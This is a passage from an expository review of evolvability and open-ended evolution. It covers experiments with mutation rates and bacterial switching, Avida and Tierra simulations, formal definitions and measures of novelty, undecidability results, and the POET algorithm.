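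The gain in fitness was small, and the harm from extra mutations mattered more over time. Suppose a normal cell acquires a new harmful mutation once in 5,000 divisions and a fast-mutating cell once in 50. In a large asexual population, harmful mutations eventually lower average fitness by roughly the rate at which they arise, so the loss is about 0.02 per cent for the normal cells and 2 per cent for the others. A 2 per cent loss matters little while useful mutations add 10 per cent each. Once they add only 1 per cent, a mutation that restores accurate copying can raise fitness more than any of them. Most of the fast-mutating lineages later evolved lower mutation rates.

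Fast-mutating lineages also tend to lose the ability to digest foods they no longer encounter. But the six fast-mutating populations had not become significantly more susceptible to antibiotics than the other six, so high mutation rates don't explain every lost ability. The bacteria seem to have become more susceptible mainly through side effects of useful mutations.

The kinds of mutation matter as well as the number. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Deepa Agashe's group altered which mutations *E. coli* tends to make. Strains that favoured normally rare kinds of mutation had more useful mutations available, while strains with a stronger version of the usual bias had up to ten times fewer, presumably because evolution had already used many of the improvements that common mutations provide. Consuegra, Gaffé and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations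 both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment* that mutations caused by mobile pieces of DNA can also help or hinder further adaptation.

### Making random changes workable

A lineage can also become more adaptable without mutating more often, if its development turns more of its mutations into workable changes. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives the example of limb length. If each limb grows independently, an animal needs several mutations to become taller and may be lopsided in the meantime. If the limbs share a growth control, one mutation lengthens them all.

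Shared control is a drawback when selection favors longer front legs alone. In 1996, Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued that adaptability depends on a modular genotype-phenotype map. Such a map could evolve when selection repeatedly changes one group of traits while keeping another constant, because variants whose mutations affect only the first group would have an advantage.

Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart emphasized developmental processes that adjust to the rest of the body. Their 1998 account of evolvability, quoted in *Biological Evolvability*, includes reducing the number of mutations a new trait requires. For example, a mutation that lengthens a leg bone does not need matching mutations for nerves and blood vessels. An embryo produces more nerve cells than it needs, and those that fail to connect to a target die. Blood vessels grow towards tissue short of oxygen. These processes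 also help every embryo cope with ordinary variation in growth, so selection can favour them for their present benefits.

Conrad saw a conflict between adaptability and stability. More parts and more interactions create more routes from one fitness peak to another, but they also make an organism easier to upset. He relied on a result by the ecologist Robert May about large systems with random interactions. If a system has m parts, any two of them interact with probability C, and s is the typical strength of an interaction, it is almost certain to be unstable when

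s√(mC) > 1

With 100 parts and C = 0.1, interactions must be weaker than about 0.32 for the system to have a good chance of being stable. With 1,000 parts, the limit is 0.1. Conrad's solution was many redundant parts with weak interactions, so that breaking one connection changes a function only slightly. In an ordinary computer program, changing one symbol usually breaks something. Redundant parts use energy, but Conrad thought they would spread by hitchhiking. May's formula describes random systems, and organisms are not random, so it supports Conrad's argument only by analogy.

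### How robustness hides variation and adds to it

An organism is robust to mutation if most mutations leave its phenotype unchanged. Robustness can reduce adaptability, because selection cannot act on a change that has no effect, but it also lets neutral mutations spread a population across a neutral network, from which it can reach more phenotypes. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) used a general population model to find out when each effect matters more.

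A simplified example shows how the two effects compare. Imagine 100 alternative phenotypes, one of which will be useful when the environment changes. Each genotype can produce only five of them by mutation, and which five depends on the genotype. Two populations each produce 1,000 mutants a generation. In the fragile population, every mutation changes the phenotype. These changes are harmful until the environment changes, so all surviving individuals have the same genotype. In the robust population, 80 per cent of mutations don't affect the phenotype, and its members have spread evenly over 60 genotypes.

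| | Fragile population | Robust population |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants with a new phenotype, per generation | 1,000 | 200 |
| Chance that the useful phenotype is within reach | 5% | 95% |
| Average number of useful mutants per generation | 10 | 2 |

The fragile population's higher average is misleading, because the population produces about 200 useful mutants every generation in one case out of 20 and none in the other 19. The robust population produces fewer visible changes but can nearly always reach the useful one.

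If every genotype can mutate into all 100 phenotypes, spreading out no longer brings anything new within reach. Both populations can always produce the useful phenotype, and the fragile one does so five times as often. Draghi and colleagues found that neutral diversity can speed up adaptation if an individual can reach only some of the phenotypes in the landscape by mutation. Population size and mutation rate matter too, because a small population with few mutations cannot spread over many genotypes.

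The RNA enzymes described earlier, which adapted faster after accumulating hidden variation, fit this account. But robustness does not always help. Li and colleagues compared *E. coli* populations with one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. Those with two copies tolerated more mutations but did not consistently evolve a new colour faster, and often one copy stopped working.

### Bacteria that had to keep switching

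The most direct test of lineage competition is *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025). The experiment used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which evolves back and forth between two types in unshaken tubes. One type makes a lot of cellulose and forms a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Once a mat exists, mutants that make no cellulose can live in it without using resources to build it. When these mutants grow alone, they use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours mat-formers again.

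The researchers started four groups of eight lineages, each group from a single mat-forming genotype. Each lineage had six days to produce a mutant without cellulose. The researchers used one colony of that type to start a new tube, where the lineage had three days to produce a mat-former, and the cycle then repeated. Every switch therefore required a new mutation. If a lineage failed, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage from the same group. Selection worked on cells within each tube and on lineages across tubes.

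One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, a lineage with damaged DNA repair took over, and mutation rates across the genome rose 300-fold and 350-fold. The fourth group kept its normal overall mutation rate through 80 switches, but one gene became extremely mutable.

This gene keeps cellulose production off, and cells in which it is broken form mats. The gene has a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC, near its beginning. An extra copy of this sequence shifts the boundaries of all the three-letter codons after it, which breaks the gene. Removing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does adding two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences can slip out of line while the cell copies its DNA, which adds or removes repeats, and longer runs slip more often.

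The switch took a long history to develop. Before the successful lineage spread, the gene and the DNA just in front of it had acquired 24 mutations, each of which had produced one of the required types. Some damaged the gene's protein, and others compensated by making the gene more active. Its activity eventually rose 30-fold, and highly active genes mutate more. The researchers measured how often insertions or deletions shifted the gene's reading frame:

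| Stage | Extra copies of the sequence | Rate relative to the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0 | 1 |
| Start of the successful lineage's spread | 0 | 3 |
| One switch later | 1 | about 450 |
| Highest number in the main experiment | 5 | more than 10,000 |

Switching also became more reliable. Once changes in the repeat became common, lineages went extinct at 10 per cent of switches, down from 26 per cent. Cells that inherited the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had changed type through another mutation, though the uncertainty was large (1.8 to 12.9 times).

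In a harder test, the researchers then started 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy, cut the population size 30-fold and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed at the next switch. Lineages that gained copies survived. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average and as many as 16.

Fast switching probably also gave lineages more time to improve in other ways. Of 91 switches from mat-former to non-mat-former that involved the repeat, 21 per cent came with an additional mutation elsewhere, compared with 6 per cent of the 167 switches that did not involve it. Some of these additional mutations were useful, including two that together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40 per cent.

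This experiment offers a way around the drought problem. Each mutation that built the switch produced the type needed at the time, so none had to survive for many generations without a benefit. Lineages reached the same types by different mutations, which left them with different chances of switching again, and competition then favoured the lineages more likely to switch.

It's much less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The researchers call their regime contrived, and without replacements all four groups would have died out early. Only one group evolved the local switch, and it had to alternate between the same two types throughout. Disease-causing bacteria probably come closest to these conditions, since they repeatedly face immune systems and often pass through bottlenecks of a few cells. Many have similar repeats in genes that affect how they interact with their host,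 which is consistent with competition between lineages having produced the repeats but doesn't prove it. Large sexual populations in slowly changing environments have little in common with the experiment.

### Changing environments in simulations

In simulations, researchers can check every possible mutation of an organism. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) used Avida, a system in which self-copying computer programs compete for space. They alternated between two environments, each rewarding certain logical tasks and punishing others. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program in each population and tested more than three million versions with one or two mutations.

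When the environment had switched about every 30 generations, a typical program had about 46,000 mutants perfectly suited to the other environment. When it had switched about every 300 generations, there were about 4,600, and in a constant environment there was usually one or none. When the environment had changed randomly among 64 possibilities, there were only 16 such mutants. The programs had moved to places in the landscape where a few mutations could turn a specialist in one environment into a specialist in the other.

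When mutation rates could evolve too, they fell to very low levels in constant and rapidly switching environments but stayed high when the environment switched every 30 generations. The programs then faced 127 entirely new tasks. Those that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate learned about the same number of new tasks whatever their history. Programs with evolved rates learned about 42 if they came from the 30-generation environment and 18 if they came from the rapidly switching one, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. Transferring only the evolved mutation rates into the fixed-rate programs reproduced these differences. Programs therefore benefited from a well-placed genotype in familiar environments and from a high mutation rate in new ones.

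These programs reproduce asexually and cannot sense their environment, and the system of rewards and punishments ruled out generalists. *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such results depend on the particular environments. Its simulated organisms were rows of cells whose gene networks had to produce a target that alternated between two patterns. The researchers tried 105 pairs of targets and examined 15 in detail.

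The outcome depended heavily on the pair. In two of the 15, a growing share of offspring were fitter than their parent just after a switch, much as in Avida. In two others, populations evolved a single genotype that could produce both patterns by responding to the starting state of its cells, so they needed no new mutations. By the researchers' measures, adaptability did not evolve in many cases. Alternating targets could also make things worse, for example by leaving a population on a flat, low part of the next landscape, where hardly any mutation had an effect. Average fitness and robustness rose more consistently, perhaps because populations that keep moving tend to settle on broad peaks. A changing environment is therefore not enough to make adaptability evolve. The landscape must also have places where good solutions to both environments lie close together, and the population must be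 able to reach them.

### What can a lineage learn?

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) compare these changes to learning. Valiant asked which rules selection can learn. Watson and Szathmáry suggest that evolution can also use past experience to direct later changes, which might explain how adaptability evolves. The similarity to learning is clearest in models of gene regulation. If past environments repeatedly favoured two traits together, selection favours regulatory connections that make the traits change together, much as training a neural network strengthens connections that lead to rewards.

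A simple example has four traits, each of which can be large (1) or small (0). Past environments have favoured 1100, 0011 and 1111, so the first two traits always matched, and so did the last two. A lineage that has evolved one control gene for each pair can move from 1100 to 0000 with a single mutation, even though no past environment favoured 0000. A lineage with a separate gene for each trait needs two mutations and passes through a form in which the first two traits differ. But the shared control genes become a handicap if the next environment favours 1010, because the first lineage cannot reach that form until the paired traits come under separate control, while the second still needs only two mutations.

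*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) uses snakes to illustrate the same difference. A nervous system may recognize only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it may recognize what snakes have in common. Both work as long as all the snakes are rattlesnakes, so selection in that environment does not directly favour the general solution. Simulations of gene networks suggest that random variation in the environment and a penalty for each regulatory connection can still favour the general solution, because both work against solutions that fit past conditions too closely.

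In such models, the two processes can follow the same mathematics, so the comparison is more than a metaphor. It is weaker for whole organisms. A lineage learns only through the births and deaths of its members, and it must meet the same conditions again before mutations erase what it has learned. That may be why the intermediate rate of switching worked best in Avida.

The simulations also show when past evolution helps with new problems. The fixed-rate programs in Avida gained nothing from their history when they faced 127 unrelated tasks. In Petak and colleagues' experiments, some networks that could produce both targets also produced the right pattern from starting states that were new to them. The same simple rule generated all of these patterns, and the networks had evolved an approximation of it.

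## How can unbounded novelty be defined and measured?

The bacteria with the highly mutable gene became better at evolving, but they only alternated between the same two types. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "new" or on a way to count new things, and they need both to decide whether a process is open-ended. Taylor and colleagues concluded from their workshop that there is more than one interesting kind of open-endedness.

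The snowflake yeast described earlier, with its longer cells, doubled chromosomes and reproducing clusters, shows where the definitions differ. It can be compared with an imaginary strain whose clusters gain one cell every day, forever, and change in no other way. Their size is new every day, but most people would not call this strain inventive.

### New compared with what?

*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) defines novelty relative to a model, meaning a scientist's description of the system. Suppose a biologist describes the yeast as a set of strains, each with a cell length and a growth rate. Longer cells are then a variation, because the model already includes cell length. A doubled set of chromosomes is an innovation, because the biologist has to add something to the model. The first cluster that reproduces as a unit is a case of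 emergence, because the biologist has to change the "meta-model", the language in which the model is written. That language had terms for cells and their properties but none for a body made of cells.

Banzhaf and his co-authors call a system open-ended if it can keep producing innovations or emergent novelties, rather than only variations. Emergence happens only once for each new level, so new kinds of cluster that appear later at that level count as innovations.

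The imaginary strain is not open-ended if cluster size is a variable in the model, because each day's change then counts only as variation. But a biologist who listed every size as a separate kind would record an innovation every day. The researchers accept that the answer depends on the model. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is open-ended.

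Tim Taylor built on this scheme in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019). He distinguishes exploratory, expansive and transformational open-endedness, which correspond closely to variation, innovation and emergence. Exploration finds new points in a known space of possible behaviours, expansion enlarges the space, and transformation introduces a new kind of behaviour. Unlike Banzhaf and his co-authors, Taylor counts endless exploration as a kind of open-endedness, though a less interesting one.

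Taylor argues that reproduction, variation and selection explain only exploratory novelty. Expansive and transformational novelty also depend on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their environment. He emphasizes components with useful properties in more than one domain. One example is an enzyme in the duck's lens that both processes sugar and bends light.

### New to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the observer part of the definition. They wrote it for AI research, but it applies to any process that produces a sequence of things, such as daily photographs of the yeast. After seeing the first t photographs, an observer predicts photograph T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for its average over chance. The process shows novelty if there is always a later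 photograph that is even harder to predict:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if a longer history always improves the prediction:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A process that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer. Suppose the loss is T − t. After 10 photographs, the observer's loss is 10 for day 20 and 20 for day 30, so the future gets harder to predict. After 15 photographs, the loss for day 20 falls to 5, so the extra history helped.

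The imaginary strain fails this test because, once the observer has worked out that clusters gain one cell a day, every future photograph is equally easy to predict. Random noise also fails, because an observer watching television static soon learns how the dots are distributed, and after that later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels at random, the observer keeps being surprised, but past channels do not help to predict the next one.

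Observers can disagree about whether a process is open-ended. A series of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse cannot learn from them and an alien with vast knowledge of flight may find nothing new in them. Memory also matters, because someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and the later ones will then stop becoming easier to understand. Hughes and his co-authors also allow for a time limit. They estimate that AdA, an AI agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, started to run out of novelty after about a month, so it was open-ended only over shorter periods.

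Once researchers fix the observer, they can test the claim by experiment. Hughes and colleagues suggest using people, language models or a learning algorithm to make the predictions. The exact conditions are hard to meet, because a process is no longer learnable if one misleading photograph raises the observer's expected loss for even a single later day. Hughes and colleagues therefore offer a weaker version that only requires such failures to be unlikely.

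In another respect, the definition is quite permissive, because a process can qualify even if the extra surprise shrinks towards nothing. For example, a loss of 1 − t/T meets both conditions but never exceeds 1. The researchers also give a version based on data compression, which replaces the loss with the number of bits the observer needs to record each new item. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

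### Counting what selection keeps

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), by Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard, proposed a way to measure novelty that doesn't depend on an observer's predictions. Standish explains the method in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*. Researchers choose which components to count, such as genes, genotypes or species. A component's activity is its number of copies, which they add up over time, so a component that stays common for a long time accumulates a lot of activity.

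A type can also become common by luck. To allow for this, the researchers run a shadow copy of the system that is as similar as possible but has no selection. They subtract the activity in the shadow run from the activity in the real one and count only positive differences. In the following toy case, a flask always holds 100 yeast cells, and types B and C arise from A by mutation:

| Type | Real run, days 1 to 4 | Shadow run, days 1 to 4 | Accumulated excess by day 4 |
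|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 70, 30, 10 | 100, 95, 92, 90 | 0 |
| B | 0, 30, 65, 60 | 0, 5, 6, 4 | 25 + 59 + 56 = 140 |
| C | 0, 0, 5, 30 | 0, 0, 2, 6 | 3 + 24 = 27 |

Diversity on day 4 is 3, because three types are present. The mean accumulated activity is (0 + 140 + 27)/3, or about 56. New activity is the number of types that cross a threshold, divided by diversity. Suppose we set the threshold at 20, because drift alone rarely takes a new type that far. B crosses it on day 2, when there are two types, so new activity is 0.5. New activity is 0 on day 3 and 0.33 on day 4, when C crosses.

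Four days are too few to classify the flask, because the classes depend on long-term trends:

| Class | Diversity | Mean accumulated activity | New activity | What it would look like in the flask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bounded | zero | zero | No type does better than in the shadow run |
| 2 | bounded | unbounded | zero | B takes over and nothing ever replaces it |
| 3 | bounded | bounded | positive | New types keep replacing old ones |
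| 4 | unbounded | positive | positive | New types keep arriving and more and more coexist |

Bedau regarded class 4 as the mark of unbounded creativity, but the number of coexisting types is an odd test of novelty. A flask that always held three types would be in class 3 even if each new type was stranger than the last. If the researchers counted each cluster size as a component, the imaginary strain would be in class 3 if larger clusters kept displacing smaller ones, and in class 4 if all the sizes could coexist.

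### The dispute over the fossil record

Bedau's group placed the fossil record since the start of the Cambrian period, about 540 million years ago, in class 4, because diversity had grown strongly and new groups kept appearing and persisting. They had no shadow run for comparison, since nobody can rerun the history of life without selection. Instead, they assumed that poorly adapted families would usually die out before leaving fossils.

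The main dispute is whether diversity really grew without limit. Younger rocks are more plentiful and easier to sample, which makes recent diversity look higher. Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic Trends in the Global Diversity of Marine Invertebrates*, corrected for uneven sampling in data representing 3.5 million specimens. They found only a modest rise, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago. Diversity in the past 23 million years was less than twice its level in the mid-Palaeozoic.

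Standish points to another possible cause of growth, the break-up of the supercontinent Pangaea. Ecologists have found that the number of species in a region rises with roughly the 0.3 power of its area. A continent one-sixth the size of Pangaea would then hold about 58 per cent as many species, and six such continents with no species in common would together hold about 3.5 times as many as Pangaea (6 × 0.58). This rough estimate assumes almost no migration. But if it is even partly right, a good deal of the growth came from continents splitting, which cannot continue forever.

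These objections weaken the case for class 4 more than the case for continuing novelty. If diversity has levelled off while new families keep replacing old ones, the record belongs in class 3.

### What the counts miss

Activity statistics also depend on choosing the right components in advance. At the York workshop, David Ackley objected that this makes it impossible to detect major transitions. Someone counting yeast cells would see some genotypes spread, but not that clusters had become the units that reproduce. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) adds that a component can acquire a new function. A count of genes would have missed this in the duck's lens protein, since the gene already existed.

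Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues proposed measuring several features separately in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019). Their method first discards types that leave no descendants after a set period. This filter does much the same job as the shadow run, because most harmful and unlucky mutants soon disappear. The remaining types provide four measures:

- Change is the number of types that were absent at the previous measurement.
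- Novelty is the number of types that have never appeared before.
- Complexity is the highest complexity of any type, for example the number of sites in its genome where a mutation would affect fitness.
- Ecology is the diversity of types, which takes account of how common each one is.

If the population in a flask alternates forever between types A and B, the change metric stays positive but the novelty metric falls to zero. The ecology metric is usually Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each type's share of the population. Two equally common types give 1 bit, and a 90:10 split gives about 0.47 bits.

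The separate measures make it harder to mistake one kind of progress for another. The imaginary strain, for instance, could score for novelty every day without becoming more complex, because the same genome could build clusters of every size. But researchers still have to decide what counts as a type, and measuring complexity may require testing every site in a genome. López-Díaz and his co-authors object that some of the measures make sense only in Avida, the system of self-copying programs described earlier.

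### Can a program know when adaptation will happen?

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, use the theory of computation to study open-endedness. Their systems follow a fixed rule with no randomness and have infinitely many possible states. A state is adapted if a short program can use it to work out the relevant facts about the environment, such as where the food is. They write this condition as K(E | M) ≤ ε, where K(E | M) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment E from the state M. Their theorem concerns systems that are adapted at infinitely many times.

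In their basic definition, a system is open-ended if every state is followed, sooner or later, by a more complex one. A program that just lists all the whole numbers can pass this test, and so can the imaginary yeast. The researchers therefore define strong open-endedness, in which complexity must also not keep falling back. If C is complexity and state i comes before state j, then

C(i) ≤ C(j) + γ(j)

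where γ(j) is the permitted drop, which has to grow more slowly than complexity itself.

The theorem uses measures of complexity that give low scores to random sequences. One of them, sophistication, splits a short description of a sequence into a program that captures the pattern and the raw data that the program needs, then counts only the length of the program. A record of a million coin tosses takes about a million bits to describe, but almost all of them are raw data, so its sophistication is close to zero.

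According to the theorem, if the adapted states of such a system show strong open-endedness, no program can list the times at which they occur. The proof starts from the opposite assumption:

1. Suppose a program could find the time of the i-th adapted state for any i. Running the system up to that time would then produce the state itself.
2. The two steps together make one fixed program, P, which turns the number i into the i-th adapted state.
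3. Infinitely many numbers have no pattern that would allow a much shorter description. If i is such a number, running P on i is close to the shortest way to describe the state, because anyone who has the state and P can recover i.
4. In this description P is the pattern and i is raw data. P has the same length for every i, so the sophistication of these states grows no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of i, which is only about 8 when i is 10¹⁰⁰.
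5. Complexity therefore keeps returning to a very low level, which strong open-endedness rules out.

The same argument applies to the system's complete history, because its rule generates every state in order. Strong open-endedness can therefore appear only in a selection of states that no program can pick out. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also link adaptation to Turing's unsolvable problem of telling which programs will stop. They construct a system that becomes adapted exactly when a given program stops, so a method that could always predict adaptation would also solve Turing's problem.

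The theorem applies only to systems with infinitely many states and no element of chance, so it does not show that life on Earth is undecidable. Its converse is false, since a system can be undecidable without being open-ended. The example given of strong open-endedness is a search for the longest-running program of each length, which no computer can carry out in general. Nor can anyone check the condition in a real population, because no program can compute these measures of complexity in every case.

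Undecidability also does not prevent useful forecasts. One can run such a system for a billion steps, or predict particular cases correctly. The theorem rules out any single program that lists infinitely many of the adapted times. The researchers conjecture that similar limits hold for every suitable measure of complexity, but they admit that an algorithm by the physicist Charles Bennett may be a counterexample.

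### A test with networks of switches

López-Díaz and his co-authors tried to turn these ideas into something a computer can measure. They used random Boolean networks, in which each node is on or off and a random table determines its next state from the states of a few others. Biologists use such networks as simple models of gene regulation. An ordinary network with fixed rules always ends up in a repeating cycle. The researchers scored a run of T steps with the formula

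Ω(T) = (1/T²) × Σ d × k

where k is the length of a cycle, d is the time the network spends in that recurrent pattern, and the sum covers all the patterns found during the run. If a network enters a four-state cycle after 10 steps, Ω is 0.036 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 1,000. Pure noise also scores close to zero, because it never stays in a pattern for long. A high score requires long cycles and long stays in them.

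The simulations covered 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each level of connectivity, with each network run for a million steps. They included ordinary networks and several kinds that could change their behaviour, for example by switching between sets of rules at random. When all the nodes updated together, rule-switching scored highest in sparsely connected networks. In densely connected ones, the highest scores came from gates that depended on whether some or all of certain other nodes were on. When the nodes updated in random groups and the wiring was less even, rule-switching scored almost nothing, while the gates still did best at high connectivity. Ordinary networks scored close to zero throughout.

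These results are weak evidence about open-endedness. The researchers chose the best-scoring settings for each mechanism before comparing them, which favours mechanisms with more settings to adjust. A system can also score highly just by taking a long time to repeat exactly, as some rules did in a further test on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that follow simple rules. The experiment does not test the undecidability theorem, because a network of 100 switches has a finite number of states. López-Díaz and colleagues describe Ω as a measure of recurring novelty over a limited period, not a complete test of open-endedness.

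### Finite worlds and finite records

Any finite system with fixed rules and no outside influence must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. A network of 100 on/off switches has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. At a billion steps a second, it could take 40 trillion years to repeat a state, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Random changes can break the cycle, but they don't add to the number of possible states, so a random system also runs out of new ones.

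*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) defines unbounded evolution in a way that works in a finite world. A device's evolution is unbounded if, while interacting with its surroundings, the device goes longer without repeating than an isolated device of the same size could. For example, an isolated device with eight states must repeat within eight steps. If a device of that size interacts with surroundings that also have eight states, the combined system has 64 states, and the device may go through a much longer sequence before repeating.

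Banzhaf and his co-authors distinguish "theoretically" from "effectively" open-ended systems. A finite system probably cannot produce novelty forever, but it is effectively open-ended as long as further innovations or emergent novelties remain possible. They think life and technology are effectively open-ended in innovation, because both have explored only a tiny fraction of the interesting possibilities.

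Banzhaf and colleagues are less sure about new levels of organization, which use up material quickly. Suppose a world has 10¹⁵ basic particles and each unit contains 1,000 units of the level below. There can be a million units at the third level above the particles, a thousand at the fourth and only one at the fifth. Selection would weaken long before the fifth level, because drift is stronger in small populations. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore leave open whether the biosphere can keep producing new levels.

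Even in an infinite world, observation could neither confirm nor disprove that novelty will continue forever, because every record is finite and the claim is about an unlimited future. A flask that has produced new types for 10,000 days may produce its last one tomorrow, and after any period without new types, another may still appear.

Claims about a stated period avoid these problems. Researchers can report how many new types appeared in 10,000 days, as long as they say what they counted as a type and how they excluded lucky mutants. They can compare two systems if they use the same method and period for both. If they know the full set of possible types, they can estimate how much of it remains unexplored.

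Exhaustion is sometimes easier to establish than open-endedness. If an isolated system with fixed rules returns to exactly the same state, it will never produce anything new again. In a living population the evidence can only be statistical. Suppose new types have been appearing at random about once every 100 days. If that rate continued, the chance of seeing no new types during a 300-day period chosen in advance would be only about 5 per cent, so seeing none would be reasonable evidence that innovation had slowed.

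## Why do artificial evolving worlds run out of novelty?

The loss of novelty is easier to study in software than in nature, because researchers can record every organism, change one condition and run the history again. The best-known artificial worlds produced a burst of new forms and then few others. When researchers removed one limit, evolution usually went further before running into another, so no single defect explains why novelty runs out.

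### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra to see whether evolution could generate diversity inside a computer. Its organisms are programs that share a memory of 60,000 instructions (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Each program gets a slice of processor time, which it uses to copy itself into free memory. When the memory is about 80 per cent full, a "reaper" starts deleting programs, mainly those that are old or make many errors. Mutations are random changes to the code. Ray set no goal, so a program is fit if it leaves copies.

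Ray wrote the first program in Tierra himself. It had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. A single mutation could turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for the program's end. A program with this mutation measured its own length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring were parasites. They could not reproduce alone, but programs in Tierra can run each other's code, so they used a neighbour's copying routine.

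Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Other programs began to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they took over its processor time to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Among the closely related survivors, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and cheats of 27 instructions settled between them and seized control. Ray had designed none of these relationships. But Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg point out that parasites emerge readily in evolving systems of replicators, so their appearance in Tierra is weak evidence of unusual creativity.

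In Ray's longest runs, neither large nor small programs had a built-in advantage, and long periods of little change alternated with short bursts of rapid change. Programs of about 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. Stable periods and bursts continued within this size range, but Ray saw no second change on the same scale.

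Standish says in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra, which Ray considered open-ended, and its successor Avida both eventually stop producing novelty. He measured how much of each program's code mattered to its behaviour. A program of 400 instructions would have a complexity of 34 if 366 of them could be replaced with any others without changing how it interacts with other programs. In a run of six billion instructions, programs grew from 80 to as many as 526 instructions, but their complexity did not rise. Of the 26 kinds that Standish compared, Ray's original program scored highest, at about 70, while a program of 397 instructions that appeared halfway through the run scored only 34. This suggests that the programs grew longer without gaining function, although the result comes from a single run and the method detects only behaviour that affects interactions between pairs of programs.

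### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida's programs live on a grid, and researchers can give them extra processor time for solving problems. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how a complex function evolves by rewarding programs that performed any of nine logic functions. The simplest function doubled a program's processor time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 at each position where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

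Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but perform no logic functions, and evolved for about 16,000 generations.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was essential, but populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it. They tested more genotypes than the populations with all nine rewards (an average of 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million), but without the smaller rewards, selection did not preserve the code from which EQU could develop. In the population that the researchers examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and also used 22 of those for simpler functions.

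That program's ancestors had gone through 111 steps, most of them single mutations, and 18 of these steps had lowered fitness. The second to last disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so this lineage had crossed a fitness valley much like the one between ab and AB. A harmful mutation came immediately before EQU in 5 of the 23 successful populations, and in 3 of those 5 EQU depended on it.

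The rewards also set an end point. Once a program performs all nine functions, its descendants can still evolve to copy themselves more efficiently, but they would get no reward for performing any other logic function.

### A simple, fixed environment

Standish suggests that Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust the possibilities of their fairly simple environments. The EQU experiment supports this, since a richer set of rewards led to functions that did not evolve without it. But people wrote the list of rewards, and a longer list would only delay the point at which novelty runs out.

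*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that generates its own challenges. POET pairs obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a neural network. It mutates existing courses, keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard, and trains a walker on each. It also tries walkers on each other's courses, because a skill learned on one course may be needed to solve another.

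POET ran out of novelty too. *Enhanced POET* (2020) counts each new course that was neither trivial nor impossible for all the walkers so far, provided some walker later mastered it. The original algorithm's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. It described each course with a handful of numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and few new combinations were left. The improved version describes the ground with a small neural network that can gain new parts, so it can in principle produce any landscape. Its count was still rising almost linearly when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds.

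The improved version of POET also measured novelty in a new way and had a stricter rule for moving walkers between courses. When tested separately on the old kind of course, these changes affected how much computation POET needed but did not make the courses more diverse or difficult. The richer description of the ground is therefore probably why the improved version kept producing novelty for longer.

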